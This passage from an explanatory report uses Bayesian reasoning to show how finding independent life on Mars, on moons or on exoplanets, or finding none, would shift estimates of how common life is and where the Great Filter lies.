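Transfer between stars is rarer still. Adams and Napier (2022), in *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems*, considered two periods: the Sun's first hundred million years or so, when it probably belonged to a cluster of young stars, and the billions of years since. Stars in a cluster are closer together and move more slowly relative to one another, so they capture each other's rocks more easily. For the cluster, the expected number of times that life from another system took hold on Earth is

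10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴ × (3 × 10⁻¹²) × 10⁻⁴ × f = 3 × 10⁻⁵ × f.

The factors are the number of rocks each star contributes to the cluster, the chance that the solar system captures a given rock, the share of rocks that carry life, the share of captured rocks that land on Earth, and the chance f that an arrival starts a lasting population. Adams and Napier had no way to estimate f but expected it to be small. For the period since the Sun left the cluster, the result is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × f. The share of rocks that carry life could be about thirty times higher or lower than assumed. The cluster figure also assumes that life can arise within the cluster's short lifetime.

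A more optimistic calculation leads to a similar conclusion. *The Implications of Oumuamua on Panspermia* (Cao, Plavchan and Summers, 2024) estimates that transfer might have seeded up to 100,000 of the galaxy's roughly one billion Earth-sized planets in habitable zones, or at most about one in 10,000. Life on a planet of another star would therefore almost certainly be unrelated to ours.

Life on two planets around the same star could have a single origin, because rocks might carry it from one to the other. The planets of TRAPPIST-1 orbit so close together that, according to *Enhanced interplanetary panspermia in the TRAPPIST-1 system* (2017), the share of rocks that pass between neighbours is comparable to the share that fall back where they came from. If astronomers found life on two of those planets, they should not count it as two origins without further evidence.

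An origin independent of Earth life is easiest to presume for life on a planet of another star, followed by Enceladus, then Europa, and lastly Mars. But life is also hardest to confirm on planets of other stars, as the dispute over K2-18b illustrates.

### Testing for a common ancestor

For Mars in particular, biologists would need to examine the organisms themselves for features that all life on Earth shares but that life elsewhere could plausibly do without.

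Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, mostly come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. Proteins on Earth use the left-handed form. McKay (2004), in *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?*, points out that a sample with mostly right-handed amino acids would be evidence of both life and a separate origin. Mostly left-handed ones would be less informative about its origin. If life settles on one form by chance, half of all separate origins would match ours, so a match favours a common ancestor by a factor of only two.

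Biologists can learn more from the choice of amino acids. Earth life builds its proteins from a standard set of 20, while meteorites contain more than 90 kinds, as Enya, Yamagishi and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Detecting Extraterrestrial Life in Exploration Missions*. Ten of the standard 20 occur in most of the meteorites that *Functional Properties of Amino Acid Side Chains as Biomarkers of Extraterrestrial Life* reviews. Life from two separate origins could easily share those ten, because both would have had them as raw material. A match among the other ten would be better evidence of common ancestry. *Xeno Amino Acids* supports this reasoning by treating the standard set as a result of evolution and not a chemical requirement. McKay mentions an opposing view, that natural selection leads all life to the same best biochemistry. If so, even a complete match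 would be weak evidence of common ancestry.

The molecule that stores genetic information is another clue. Enya and colleagues think that life elsewhere in the solar system would probably use proteins or something like them, but are unsure whether it would use DNA. Chemists have attached DNA's bases to a protein-like backbone and made additional base pairs, so alternatives to DNA may be possible. A different genetic molecule would be strong but not conclusive evidence of a separate origin. *A Proposed Geobiology-Driven Nomenclature for Astrobiological In Situ Observations and Sample Analyses* argues that DNA may itself have evolved on Earth. A lineage that left before DNA appeared could therefore be a very distant relative.

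If the organism uses DNA or RNA, biologists could compare its genetic code with that of Earth life. The code is the table that assigns each of 64 three-letter sequences to an amino acid or a stop signal. So many other assignments are possible that a nearly identical table would be hard to explain without a common ancestor.

They could also compare its genes with those that all known organisms share. A sequence that fits within a known branch of life would suggest a recent arrival, or contamination from the spacecraft. One that splits off before every known branch would suggest an ancient transfer. Finding no recognisable match would not prove a separate origin, because billions of years of mutation can erase a resemblance. The biologists Rummel and Conley have questioned whether sequences could settle the matter. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* replies that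 the comparison was proposed only for Martian life genetically similar to ours.

Most of these tests require a cell that is alive or well preserved:

| Test | Living cell | Dead cell in permafrost | Ancient fossil | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handedness of amino acids | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Set of amino acids | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Genetic molecule | Yes | If it survives | No | No |
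| Genetic code | If it has one | Perhaps | No | No |
| Comparison of sequences | If it uses DNA or RNA | If enough survives | No | No |

The oldest DNA that Enya and colleagues mention came from a mammoth frozen for about a million years, while the oldest fossil cells are 3.5 billion years old. Amino acids last longer than DNA, but heat gradually turns a sample of one handedness into an equal mixture of left- and right-handed forms. McKay therefore warned that even a convincing Martian fossil would not prove a second origin of life. He proposed drilling into old permafrost in the southern highlands of Mars, where cold may have preserved the biochemistry of long-dead microbes.

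### What each answer would mean for the filter

In 1998 Hanson distinguished three cases for Martian life, including an independent origin and transfer between Mars and Earth. If Martian life arose independently, the whole path from dead matter to simple cells must be "pretty easy" unless Earth and Mars shared some unusual environment. If life spread from one planet to the other, finding it on Mars would teach us little about how easily life begins.

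In the third case, life came to the solar system from an older star system. Hanson thought this could help explain why the earliest known life was already so complex, because the first steps would have had perhaps ten billion years instead of the roughly half a billion available on the young Earth. When the chance of completing n trial-and-error steps is small, it grows as the nth power of the time available. Having twenty times as long would therefore make completing three hard steps 8,000 (20³) times as likely.

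That is still far too little to make transfer the better explanation. The other stars in the Sun's birth cluster were about as old as the Sun, so a much older source must lie outside the cluster, and the transfer rate for rocks from outside applies. Multiplying 8,000 by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes transfer about four millionths as likely as an origin on Earth, even if life took hold from every inhabited rock that landed. Transfer would be more likely only if there were eight or more hard steps before the first cells, whereas Hanson's best fit to the fossil record had one. Adams and Napier mention a possible way around this, in which the young cluster captures a single inhabited rock from outside and life then spreads among its members.

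Transfer on this scale would also change the expected number of visible civilisations. If each origin of life populates m planets on average, that number becomes N × r × m × s × q. With m at 1,000, the origin of life could be a thousand times less probable and still leave the same number of inhabited planets. But for any given r, there would be a thousand times as many places for complex cells to evolve. The combined probability of the later steps would then have to be a thousand times lower to explain why we see no civilisations, and some of those steps may be ahead of us.

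Related life on Mars would still show that cells can survive launch, flight and landing, that Mars was habitable for them, and that f is probably not vanishingly small. Scientists would then have reason to count more planets as suitable for life, and more reason to suspect a shared origin whenever they found life on two neighbouring worlds.

A relative of Earth life would also show how evolution proceeded after the two populations separated. *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* argues that complex cells would seldom have travelled from Earth to Mars, because they appeared after the exchange of rock had declined, and that any that arrived would have faced very hostile conditions. Animals would have been even less likely to survive the launch. Traspas and Burchell (2021), in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, found that tardigrades, tiny animals known for their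 toughness, did not survive shocks above 1.14 gigapascals. The ancestors of any animal fossilized on Mars would therefore probably have been microbes that arrived or originated there, and became complex on Mars. Even if life began only once, complex cells and multicellular bodies would have evolved twice, so Bostrom's worry about those steps would still apply.

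## How common life would be after one find, or none

If biologists confirmed that life elsewhere began separately from life on Earth, Bostrom would conclude that life is common, which means that r, the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, is not small. A single find would justify a large increase in most people's estimate of r. Finding nothing on several dozen planets would justify only a small decrease, because r could lie anywhere between 1 and about 10⁻²², and a survey of that size tests only the top of that range.

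### Why a second origin counts for more than Earth

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, point out that a second origin of life would not be subject to the selection effect that makes life on Earth weak evidence about r. A search of Mars, or of a planet of another star, would therefore give much less biased evidence.

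Life began early on Earth, which is another clue to how common it is elsewhere. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, concluded that life would probably re-emerge often if Earth's history ran again. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) makes a stronger case for a quick start. But if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early would have observers by now, so an early start is partly what any observer should expect to see.

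Spiegel and Turner modelled the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate λ, so a planet that stays suitable for t billion years develops life with probability 1 − e^(−λt). They considered rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years and gave each order of magnitude equal weight, so the chance of a rate below 1 started at 50 per cent. On fairly optimistic assumptions about timing, life's early start on Earth reduced that chance to 12 per cent. By their formula, an independent origin on Mars within half a billion years would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

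Finding life on Mars would make a larger difference if the prior included lower rates. With a minimum of 10⁻²², the evidence from Earth alone would leave about a 40 per cent chance that the rate is below 1, while adding the Mars find would still reduce that chance to about 1 per cent. Mars would almost never have developed life at such low rates, so finding it there would nearly rule them out, however many the prior included.

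### One find in one place, ten or a thousand

A simpler model ignores timing and treats each suitable place as an independent trial that succeeds with probability r. If researchers search n places thoroughly, the chance of exactly one find is

n × r × (1 − r)^(n−1).

The conclusion they should then draw about r depends on their prior. A uniform prior makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, so someone who holds it is already 90 per cent sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in ten. A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, here from 10⁻²² to 1. It better describes someone who doesn't know even roughly how small r might be.

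| Result | Uniform prior: average r | Uniform prior: 95% sure r exceeds | Log-uniform prior: average r | Log-uniform prior: 95% sure r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One find in 1 place | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One find in 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| One find in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

For someone with the uniform prior, one find in ten places lowers the average estimate of the probability that life begins on a suitable planet from 0.5 to 0.17. Someone with the log-uniform prior starts with half their credence on values below 10⁻¹¹ and only 6 per cent on values above 0.05. If the first place searched has life, that 6 per cent rises to 95 per cent. Even one find in a thousand places would make them 95 per cent sure that life begins on at least one suitable planet in about 20,000.

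Someone with a sufficiently pessimistic prior could still doubt that life is common after one find. Suppose their prior falls off as 1/r², so that each tenfold range of r is about ten times as probable as the range above it. One find in one place would raise their median estimate of r by about eleven orders of magnitude, from 2 × 10⁻²² to only 10⁻¹¹. But that prior is hard to defend as a statement of ignorance, since it means being nearly certain that the observable universe contains hardly any life.

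The estimate also depends on how many worlds have been properly searched. If Mars is the first world anyone examines properly, life there is one find in one. If probes find nothing on Mars or Europa and then find life on Enceladus, it is one in three. Astronomers who announce a biosignature on one planet also need to count the planets they examined just as carefully without finding one.

### From two planets to millions

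Bostrom argued that two origins of life in the solar system would imply millions across the galaxy. If the galaxy has about 10¹⁰ potentially habitable planets, this requires r to be above roughly 10⁻⁴. With the log-uniform prior, finding life in the one place searched gives a 99.99 per cent probability that it is. Bostrom's "surely" is therefore reasonable if Mars is a fair test for the galaxy as a whole.

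Life on Mars may not be independent evidence of how common life is, even if biologists have excluded the transfer of living cells by meteorite. Hanson's exception for an unusual environment shared by Earth and Mars is serious because the two planets formed around the same star from the same cloud of gas and dust. If life needs some rare feature of a planetary system, the solar system must have had it for us to exist, and Mars would have benefited too.

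This can be written as r = g × h, where g is the share of planetary systems with the rare feature and h is the chance that a suitable planet in such a system develops life. Life on Mars would be evidence about h, but it would provide almost none about g, which could be one in a billion.

Suppose a biologist starts with a credence of 50 per cent that the origin of life is a fluke everywhere, 45 per cent that it is easy on any suitable planet, and 5 per cent that it is easy only in a rare kind of system. A find on Mars practically eliminates the first hypothesis. The find is equally probable under the other two, so their odds stay at nine to one, and the credence in the third doubles to 10 per cent, which more Martian fossils would not reduce.

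Spiegel and Turner's calculation has the same limitation, because it assumes that one rate applies to both planets. They acknowledge that if rates vary, observers will tend to arise where the rate is unusually high, so Earth may not be typical. Life on a planet of another star would be much better evidence about g, because our existence did not depend on that star being favourable to life.

If Earth and Mars did share a rare advantage, the improbable step would be the first on Hanson's list, the right star system, rather than the origin of life. We have already passed that step too, so Bostrom's conclusion would be much weaker.

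### One biosignature within 100 light years

Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, worked out what astronomers should conclude from detecting one biosignature on a planet of another star. They assumed 10¹⁰ potentially habitable planets in the galaxy, which puts about 3,500 within 100 light years of Earth. They put a log-uniform prior on the expected number of planets in the galaxy with detectable biosignatures, ranging from 10⁻⁵, where a galaxy like ours would almost never have one, to 10⁸.

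If astronomers searched all 3,500 planets and found exactly one biosignature, the probability that the galaxy has more than 100,000 planets with biosignatures would rise from 23 per cent to about 97 per cent. The most likely number would be around three million. One find in a smaller sample would imply a larger number, just as one find in ten places implies a higher r than one in a thousand.

A hundred thousand planets with life would be only one in 100,000 of the potentially habitable ones. The find would therefore be compatible with an r of about 10⁻⁵, which would leave up to five of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude at the origin of life. Planned surveys would cover a few dozen planets. If life on those planets is always detectable, one find among 25 would make someone with a log-uniform prior 95 per cent sure that r is above about 0.002.

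The possibility of false alarms weakens the conclusion. With Balbi and Grimaldi's prior, the chance that a complete survey would find exactly one real biosignature is only about 3 per cent. If the survey also had a 3 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, a reported detection would be about as likely to be false as real. The probability of more than 100,000 planets with life would then be about 60 per cent instead of 97. The conclusion would also be weaker if life spreads between stars, because inhabited planets would then cluster together and a find near Earth would be less representative of the galaxy.

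We would learn much less if the same complete survey found nothing. The probability that more than 100,000 planets have biosignatures would fall from 23 to 11 per cent, and the rest of the estimate would hardly change. Balbi and Grimaldi also compared an optimistic prior with a pessimistic one. One detection would favour the optimistic prior by a factor of more than 10⁸, while a null result would favour the pessimistic one by a factor of ten only if the survey covered more than 40 per cent of the planets in range.

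### What a null survey can rule out

If a share η of planets has detectable life, the chance that none of N planets shows any is (1 − η)^N. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired level of confidence, gives the formula that Haqq-Misra and colleagues use for the number of planets needed:

N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η).

For a limit of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, N is 58.4. If a telescope examined about 60 planets and found no biosignatures, we could therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that η is at most 0.05.

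NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory has a smaller target of 25 planets. *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026) states that finding no signs of life on them would put η below 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the first limit of its kind. The formula gives a limit of 11 per cent for 25 planets, and 29 are needed for 10 per cent. The group also describes a sample of 33 planets, which allows for the chance of observing an Earth twin in its first eon, when it might still be lifeless.

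In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such limits depend on the prior. They tried five priors, including an optimistic one that counts Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures. After 20 to 50 perfect observations, the choice of prior made relatively little difference. They also used a stricter standard of 99.9 per cent confidence. By that standard, finding no life on about 40 planets would limit the share with life to below 20 per cent, and finding none on about 80 would limit it to below 10 per cent.

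They applied the method to estimates of what future telescopes could observe. LIFE, a proposed space observatory, would combine infrared light from several telescopes:

| Survey that finds nothing | Planets | Upper limit at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE, 2-metre telescopes | 6 | 57% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre telescopes | 16 | 28% |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory, search for oxygen | 17 | 26% |
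| LIFE, 3.5-metre telescopes, wider habitable zone | 38 | 13% |

These upper limits depend only weakly on the prior, but a null survey barely constrains how far below the limit the true value lies. In *Testing Origin-of-Life Theories with the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, Ranjan, Schlecker and colleagues (2025) argue that finding a single biosphere would refute theories on which the origin of life is vanishingly unlikely, and that ruling out life on 20 to 50 planets would support them. The support would be much weaker than the refutation. If life arises on one planet in a hundred, a survey of 50 has a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing, so a null result favours the theory that life is vanishingly unlikely over a rate of one in a hundred by a factor of only 1.7.

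Finding no life would count more strongly against theories on which life starts easily. Ranjan and colleagues give the example of the alkaline vent theory, on which life inevitably begins wherever an ocean meets a certain kind of hydrothermal vent under an atmosphere rich in carbon dioxide. If such conditions are common, several dozen ocean planets without life would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Ranjan and colleagues favour samples of at least 50 planets, partly because a survey of that size could also test whether life occurs more often on planets that received more ultraviolet light.

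### Biospheres that a telescope would miss

A planet can have life that we cannot detect from a distance. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO): Living Worlds Working Group* (Arney, Parenteau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Earth during the middle of the Proterozoic eon. For about a billion years, oxygen may have been as low as 0.1 per cent of its present level, and methane may also have been too scarce to detect. The best sign of life, and possibly the only one, would have been ozone's absorption of near-ultraviolet light. Life confined beneath ice or rock might never change its planet's atmosphere enough to be detected from another star.

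Angerhausen and colleagues found that missed detections can limit a survey more than a small sample does. In their calculation, if 20 per cent of the negative results are wrong, the best estimate of η can never fall below 20 per cent, however many planets astronomers observe. Mistakes in choosing which planets to include matter less. If half of the targets are the wrong kind of planet, doubling the number of targets makes up for it.

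That floor assumes the worst case, in which a fifth of all the planets observed are inhabited and missed. It is more natural to suppose that the telescope misses some share f of the inhabited planets. The chance of finding nothing is then (1 − η(1 − f))^N, so a larger survey still lowers the limit on η. For 60 planets, the 95 per cent limit on η is 5 per cent if f is zero, 6 per cent if f is a fifth, 10 per cent if it is a half, and 49 per cent if it is nine tenths.

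Nobody can measure f without a sample of inhabited planets. Balbi and Grimaldi note that Earth's oxygen has been remotely detectable for about two billion years, roughly half of the planet's age, which would suggest that f is near one half if Earth is typical. Life that never evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis could be harder to find. A survey that finds nothing is therefore best treated as a limit on how common planets with easily detectable life are.

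The limit also applies to the planets astronomers choose to observe, which are rocky and receive about the right amount of starlight but may lack water or an atmosphere. If only one in ten of them were suitable for life, 60 null results would limit r to at most about a half, even with perfect detection.

### Why 5 per cent is a small step

A limit of 5 per cent on r accounts for a factor of 20, or 1.3 of the 22 orders of magnitude needed to explain why we have detected no other civilizations. The remaining 20.7 could still come from the origin of life, a later biological step or a step still ahead of us.

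A larger survey would lower this upper limit on r very slowly, because lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many planets. To show that r is below 10⁻¹⁰, astronomers would need to search about 30 billion planets and find no life, and that is more planets than Balbi and Grimaldi assume there are in the whole galaxy.

For someone with a log-uniform prior on r from 10⁻²² to 1, a survey of 60 planets that found no life, and could not have missed any, would raise the probability that r is below 10⁻¹⁰ from 55 to 60 per cent. One confirmed find among the same 60 planets would reduce that probability to less than one in 100 million. Finding Mars barren would change the estimate even less than the null survey, because Mars is only one trial.

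### The telescopes

The Habitable Worlds Observatory is still at an early stage. *How NASA Plans to Build the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a plan to develop the telescope's technology before a review at the end of the decade, when NASA and its partners could still cancel the project. The telescope's coronagraph, which blocks a star's light so that a planet beside it becomes visible, has to suppress that light to about one part in ten billion, and the telescope has to stay almost perfectly steady for hours or days.

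In October 2026, *NASA Systems Engineering Team Details HWO Mission Architecture* (Tognetti, 2026) reported on three exploratory designs for the Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO). One of the telescope's main instruments, a high-resolution camera, was still the subject of a design study in December, according to *Designing the "Eyes" of NASA's Next Great Space Telescope* (Tomaswick, 2026).

Funding is uncertain too. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* lists $150 million for the observatory in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with a request of $3.3 million. The society's *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal* lists it as under threat and gives a launch date around the 2040s.

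A ground-based search might produce results sooner. Angerhausen and colleagues cite an estimate that a planned instrument on Europe's Extremely Large Telescope could, in the best case, detect oxygen like modern Earth's on up to 19 planets in ten years. Those planets orbit small red stars, so a null result would not settle how often life begins around stars like the Sun.

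## How a discovery moves probability between the steps

A confirmed second origin of life would show that r is not tiny, but we would still see no signs of other civilizations. People would then have to assign to other steps the improbability they had attributed to the origin of life. How much of it they assign to steps still ahead of humanity depends on how likely they thought each step was before the discovery.

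### One filter and five places to put it

Suppose exactly one step is the Great Filter and all the others are easy. Someone who doesn't know which step it is could spread their credence over five candidates, as in the illustrative "Before" column below. The other columns give that person's credences after researchers confirm an independent origin of life on Mars, or after they search Mars and find nothing.

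| Where the filter is | Before | Independent life on Mars | Nothing on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 40% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Complex cells | 20% | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| Animals | 10% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Human-level intelligence and technology | 20% | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

Independent life on Mars rules out the origin of life as the filter. It doesn't favour any of the other four candidates over the others, because life would begin easily if any of them were the filter. Their combined credence therefore scales up from 60 per cent to 100, and the credence that the filter is ahead rises from 10 per cent to 0.10/0.60, or 16.7 per cent.

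Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a general form. Let d be the chance that a search of Mars finds independent life if life starts easily. If the origin of life is the filter, that chance is practically zero. So

P(ahead | find) = P(ahead) × d / [(1 − P(cleared steps)) × d] = P(ahead) / (1 − P(cleared steps)),

where the cleared steps are those that the find shows to be easy. Because d cancels, a lucky find on an unpromising planet moves the credence exactly as far as a find that everyone expected. A more complex organism clears more steps at once, which is why Bostrom considered it worse news.

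The more strongly someone suspected the step that a find clears, the more the find raises their credence that the filter is ahead. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, report that among the past steps, scientists most often suggest complex cells as the filter. They add that life's quick start on Earth could make its origin an unlikely candidate, though the selection effect weakens that evidence. Someone who agreed with them might put 20 per cent on the origin of life, 40 per cent on complex cells and 10 per cent on a future step. Martian microbes would raise that 10 per cent to only 12.5 per cent. Someone who had put 80 per cent on the origin of life and 10 per cent on a future step would go from 10 to 50 per cent.

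The rule also leaves the odds between the future and the remaining past steps unchanged. In the table, a filter at complex cells is twice as probable as a filter ahead, both before and after the find. Of the 40 percentage points that the origin of life loses, 33.3 go to other past steps and only 6.7 go to the future. Bostrom correctly wrote that a find would make the filter less likely to lie early in a planet's history and "therefore more likely still to come", but most of the probability would move to later steps that humanity has already passed.

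The same reasoning applies to evidence from Earth. In comments on an internet forum, Bradshaw considered the finding that birds and mammals have similar brain circuits made from different kinds of cells. If decent intelligence evolved twice, tool-using intelligence is less likely to be the filter. Bradshaw imagined ten possible filters behind us and two ahead. If all twelve were equally probable and the evidence completely ruled out one of the past filters, the probability that the filter is ahead would rise from 16.7 to 18.2 per cent.

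Crows are far from building a civilisation, so their intelligence doesn't show that the later steps towards one are easy. Bird and mammal intelligence may also share an origin, as life on Earth and Mars would if meteorites had carried it to Mars. Hanson noted that brains have grown relative to bodies in both birds and mammals for 65 million years. If large brains required a hard step, he reasoned, it must have happened at least 300 million years ago, before the two lineages separated. Birds and mammals would then count as one success at that step, and we would learn little from their similar brains about how hard it was.

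### What finding nothing on Mars would do

If finding life raises the credence that the filter is ahead, finding none has to lower it. Otherwise that credence could only go up, and a reasonable person would raise it without waiting for the probe's results.

The "Nothing on Mars" column assumes that d is 0.2. It is well below 1 because Mars could be lifeless even if life usually starts easily, and because a probe could miss fossils or drill in the wrong place. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.88, and

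P(ahead | nothing) = 0.10 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 9.1 per cent.

Finding no life on Mars would therefore be mildly good news. It would lower the credence by 0.9 percentage points, whereas finding life would raise it by 6.7. Sending the probe would add to what we know, but the expected credence stays at 10 per cent because finding nothing is much more probable (0.12 × 16.7 + 0.88 × 9.1 ≈ 10).

A null result from a better search would be more encouraging. If d were 0.5, it would lower the credence in a filter ahead to 7.1 per cent, but if d were 0.02, the credence would barely change. Haqq-Misra and colleagues write that a lifeless solar system would increase confidence that the filter is at or near the origin of life. With these credences, a barren Mars raises that confidence only from 40 to 45.5 per cent.

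An ambiguous result falls between the two columns. Suppose a potential biosignature left scientists 25 per cent confident that life had begun independently on Mars, which otherwise looked barren. The credence in a filter ahead would be 0.25 × 16.7 + 0.75 × 9.1, or 11 per cent. Such an announcement might make headlines everywhere, but it would justify a change of only one percentage point.

### Letting several steps share the filter

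The filter may consist of several improbable steps, some behind us and some ahead. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that published counts of hard steps tend to fall between four and six. A model that assumes a single filter is therefore unreliable in extreme cases. It would put the chance of a filter ahead at zero if biologists proved that the origin of life was hard enough to explain the silence, and at 100 per cent if astronomers found an independent civilisation at our stage.

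*The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) argues mathematically that the many branching routes to intelligence do not undermine a model that treats evolution as a single chain of steps. This answers a possible objection to such a model. Wilman and colleagues point out that life may be able to develop in many other ways, most of which never lead to a civilisation that spreads through space.

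Verendel and Häggström, whose analysis appeared online in January 2016, let all the steps share the improbability. They treat r, s and q as three unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and give each a prior. Every observation then multiplies the prior by its probability:

- The silence is N independent trials, one per planet, that all failed to produce a visible civilisation. Its probability is about e^(−Nrsq).
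- Primitive life on one other planet is a single success with probability r.
- A civilisation at humanity's level on one other planet is a single success with probability rs.

If the life is extinct, the probabilities become r(1 − s) for microbes and rs(1 − q) for a civilisation. When s and q are tiny, this makes almost no difference, so a fossil microbe is about as strong evidence as a living one. Because of the selection effect, Verendel and Häggström leave out the fact that life evolved on Earth, though they consider the issue unsettled.

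They measure humanity's prospects by the expected value of q, its average over the possibilities that remain. They start with a uniform prior for each of r, s and q, which gives r only a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being below 10⁻⁵⁰. They think such small values deserve more credence, because life might need a particular long RNA molecule to assemble by luck, so they also try a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1.

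With both priors, finding primitive life lowers the expected value of q, and finding a civilisation like ours lowers it far more. (A third prior, on which r, s and q rise and fall together, reverses the result.) Verendel and Häggström plotted these results for a range of N. The figures below are a new calculation from their model, with N at 10²²:

| Evidence | Expected q, uniform prior | Expected q, log-uniform prior |
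|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0043 |
| The silence | 0.038 | 0.0042 |
| The silence and microbes on one planet | 0.020 | 0.0035 |
| The silence and a human-level civilisation on one planet | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻²² |

Under the uniform prior, the expected value of q is about 2/ln N after the silence and about 1/ln N after the discovery of microbes, where N is the number of planets. Finding microbes therefore roughly halves the expected value whenever N is large. After the discovery of a civilisation, it is about (ln N)²/(2N).

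The halving is easier to understand in orders of magnitude. The uniform prior favours large values of r, s and q, so their product is only about as small as it must be to explain the silence, which is roughly 22 orders of magnitude below 1. Every way of dividing those 22 orders among the three is about equally probable, so each gets around seven on average. If we find life on another planet, r is probably not small, which leaves s and q to divide the 22, with about eleven each on average. The rescaling rule applies here to shares of the filter, so q's share rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or one half. If astronomers find a civilisation, s is probably not small either, and q has to account for nearly all 22.

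### Why microbes make so little difference

With the log-uniform prior, finding microbes lowers the expected value of q by only 18 per cent, from 0.0042 to 0.0035, because s could easily be small enough to be the filter.

Once someone has found microbes, r is probably close to 1, so s × q has to be below roughly 10⁻²². The prior allows s to be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and 78 of those 100 orders of magnitude lie below 10⁻²², so in most cases s is small enough to explain the silence whatever q is. Before the find, there was about a 98 per cent chance that r and s together were small enough to allow a q near 1. Afterwards, the chance that s alone is small enough is about 79 per cent. The expected value of q falls by roughly the same amount.

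Finding a civilisation at our level would rule out this possibility. Both r and s would then probably be fairly large, and only a small q could explain why no civilisation has visibly spread through space.

Much of this depends on where the prior stops. Verendel and Häggström say they chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ "somewhat arbitrarily". Repeating the calculation with other lower limits for r, s and q gives quite different results:

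| Lowest value allowed for r, s and q | Fall in expected q after finding microbes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ | 67% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 50% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 18% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2% |

The lower limit on s matters most. Suppose biologists somehow established that s is at least 10⁻¹⁰, while r and q could still be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The later evolutionary steps could then account for at most ten of the 22 orders of magnitude, and discovering microbes on another planet would lower the expected value of q from about 0.004 to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Without that limit on s, the same discovery would be only a minor disappointment.

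The small fall with the log-uniform prior shouldn't reassure anyone, because that prior is already extremely pessimistic. Before any evidence, it gives a 78 per cent chance that q is below 10⁻²². The silence leaves this almost unchanged, and finding microbes raises it to about 80 per cent. A discovery on Mars would make someone with this prior only slightly more pessimistic, partly because they already thought humanity had hardly any chance of spreading through space.

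q may not deserve the same range as r and s. A chemical accident could easily have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, since each extra part it requires multiplies the odds against it. It is harder to see why civilisations would fail that reliably. A narrower range for q would make people more hopeful at the start and make it easier for them to attribute the silence to biology.

### How much room the later steps have

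*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines how wide these ranges should be. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime L of a civilisation. The fractions include the share of suitable planets that develop life and the share of planets with life that develop intelligence. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that using a single best guess for each factor makes the silence look far more surprising than it is.

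"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine unknown factors are multiplied together, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But drawing all nine factors at random from their ranges leaves 21 per cent of galaxies empty, because the product is sometimes very small.

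Sandberg and colleagues then asked which factors the silence should make us revise. It lowers all of them, but it lowers the most uncertain one by far the most. Their prior for the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, while L ranges over only eight, from 100 years to ten billion. These are the medians before and after two kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Share of suitable planets with life | Lifetime of a civilisation |
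|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars examined | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us and that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. In a popular summary with the same title, Sandberg (2018) adds that a filter in the past does not imply we are safe.

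Finding a second origin of life would remove much of the uncertainty that supports this conclusion. Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. In their main model, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence ranges only from 0.001 to 1, or three orders of magnitude. If a discovery showed that the life factor was large, the intelligence factor could explain little of the silence, and more of the improbability would have to lie in the steps still ahead of us.

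However, they chose that narrow range for convenience. Their life factor covers only life that can evolve into something complex, so it already includes some of the obstacles that this report counts in s. A microbe on Mars might not have passed them.

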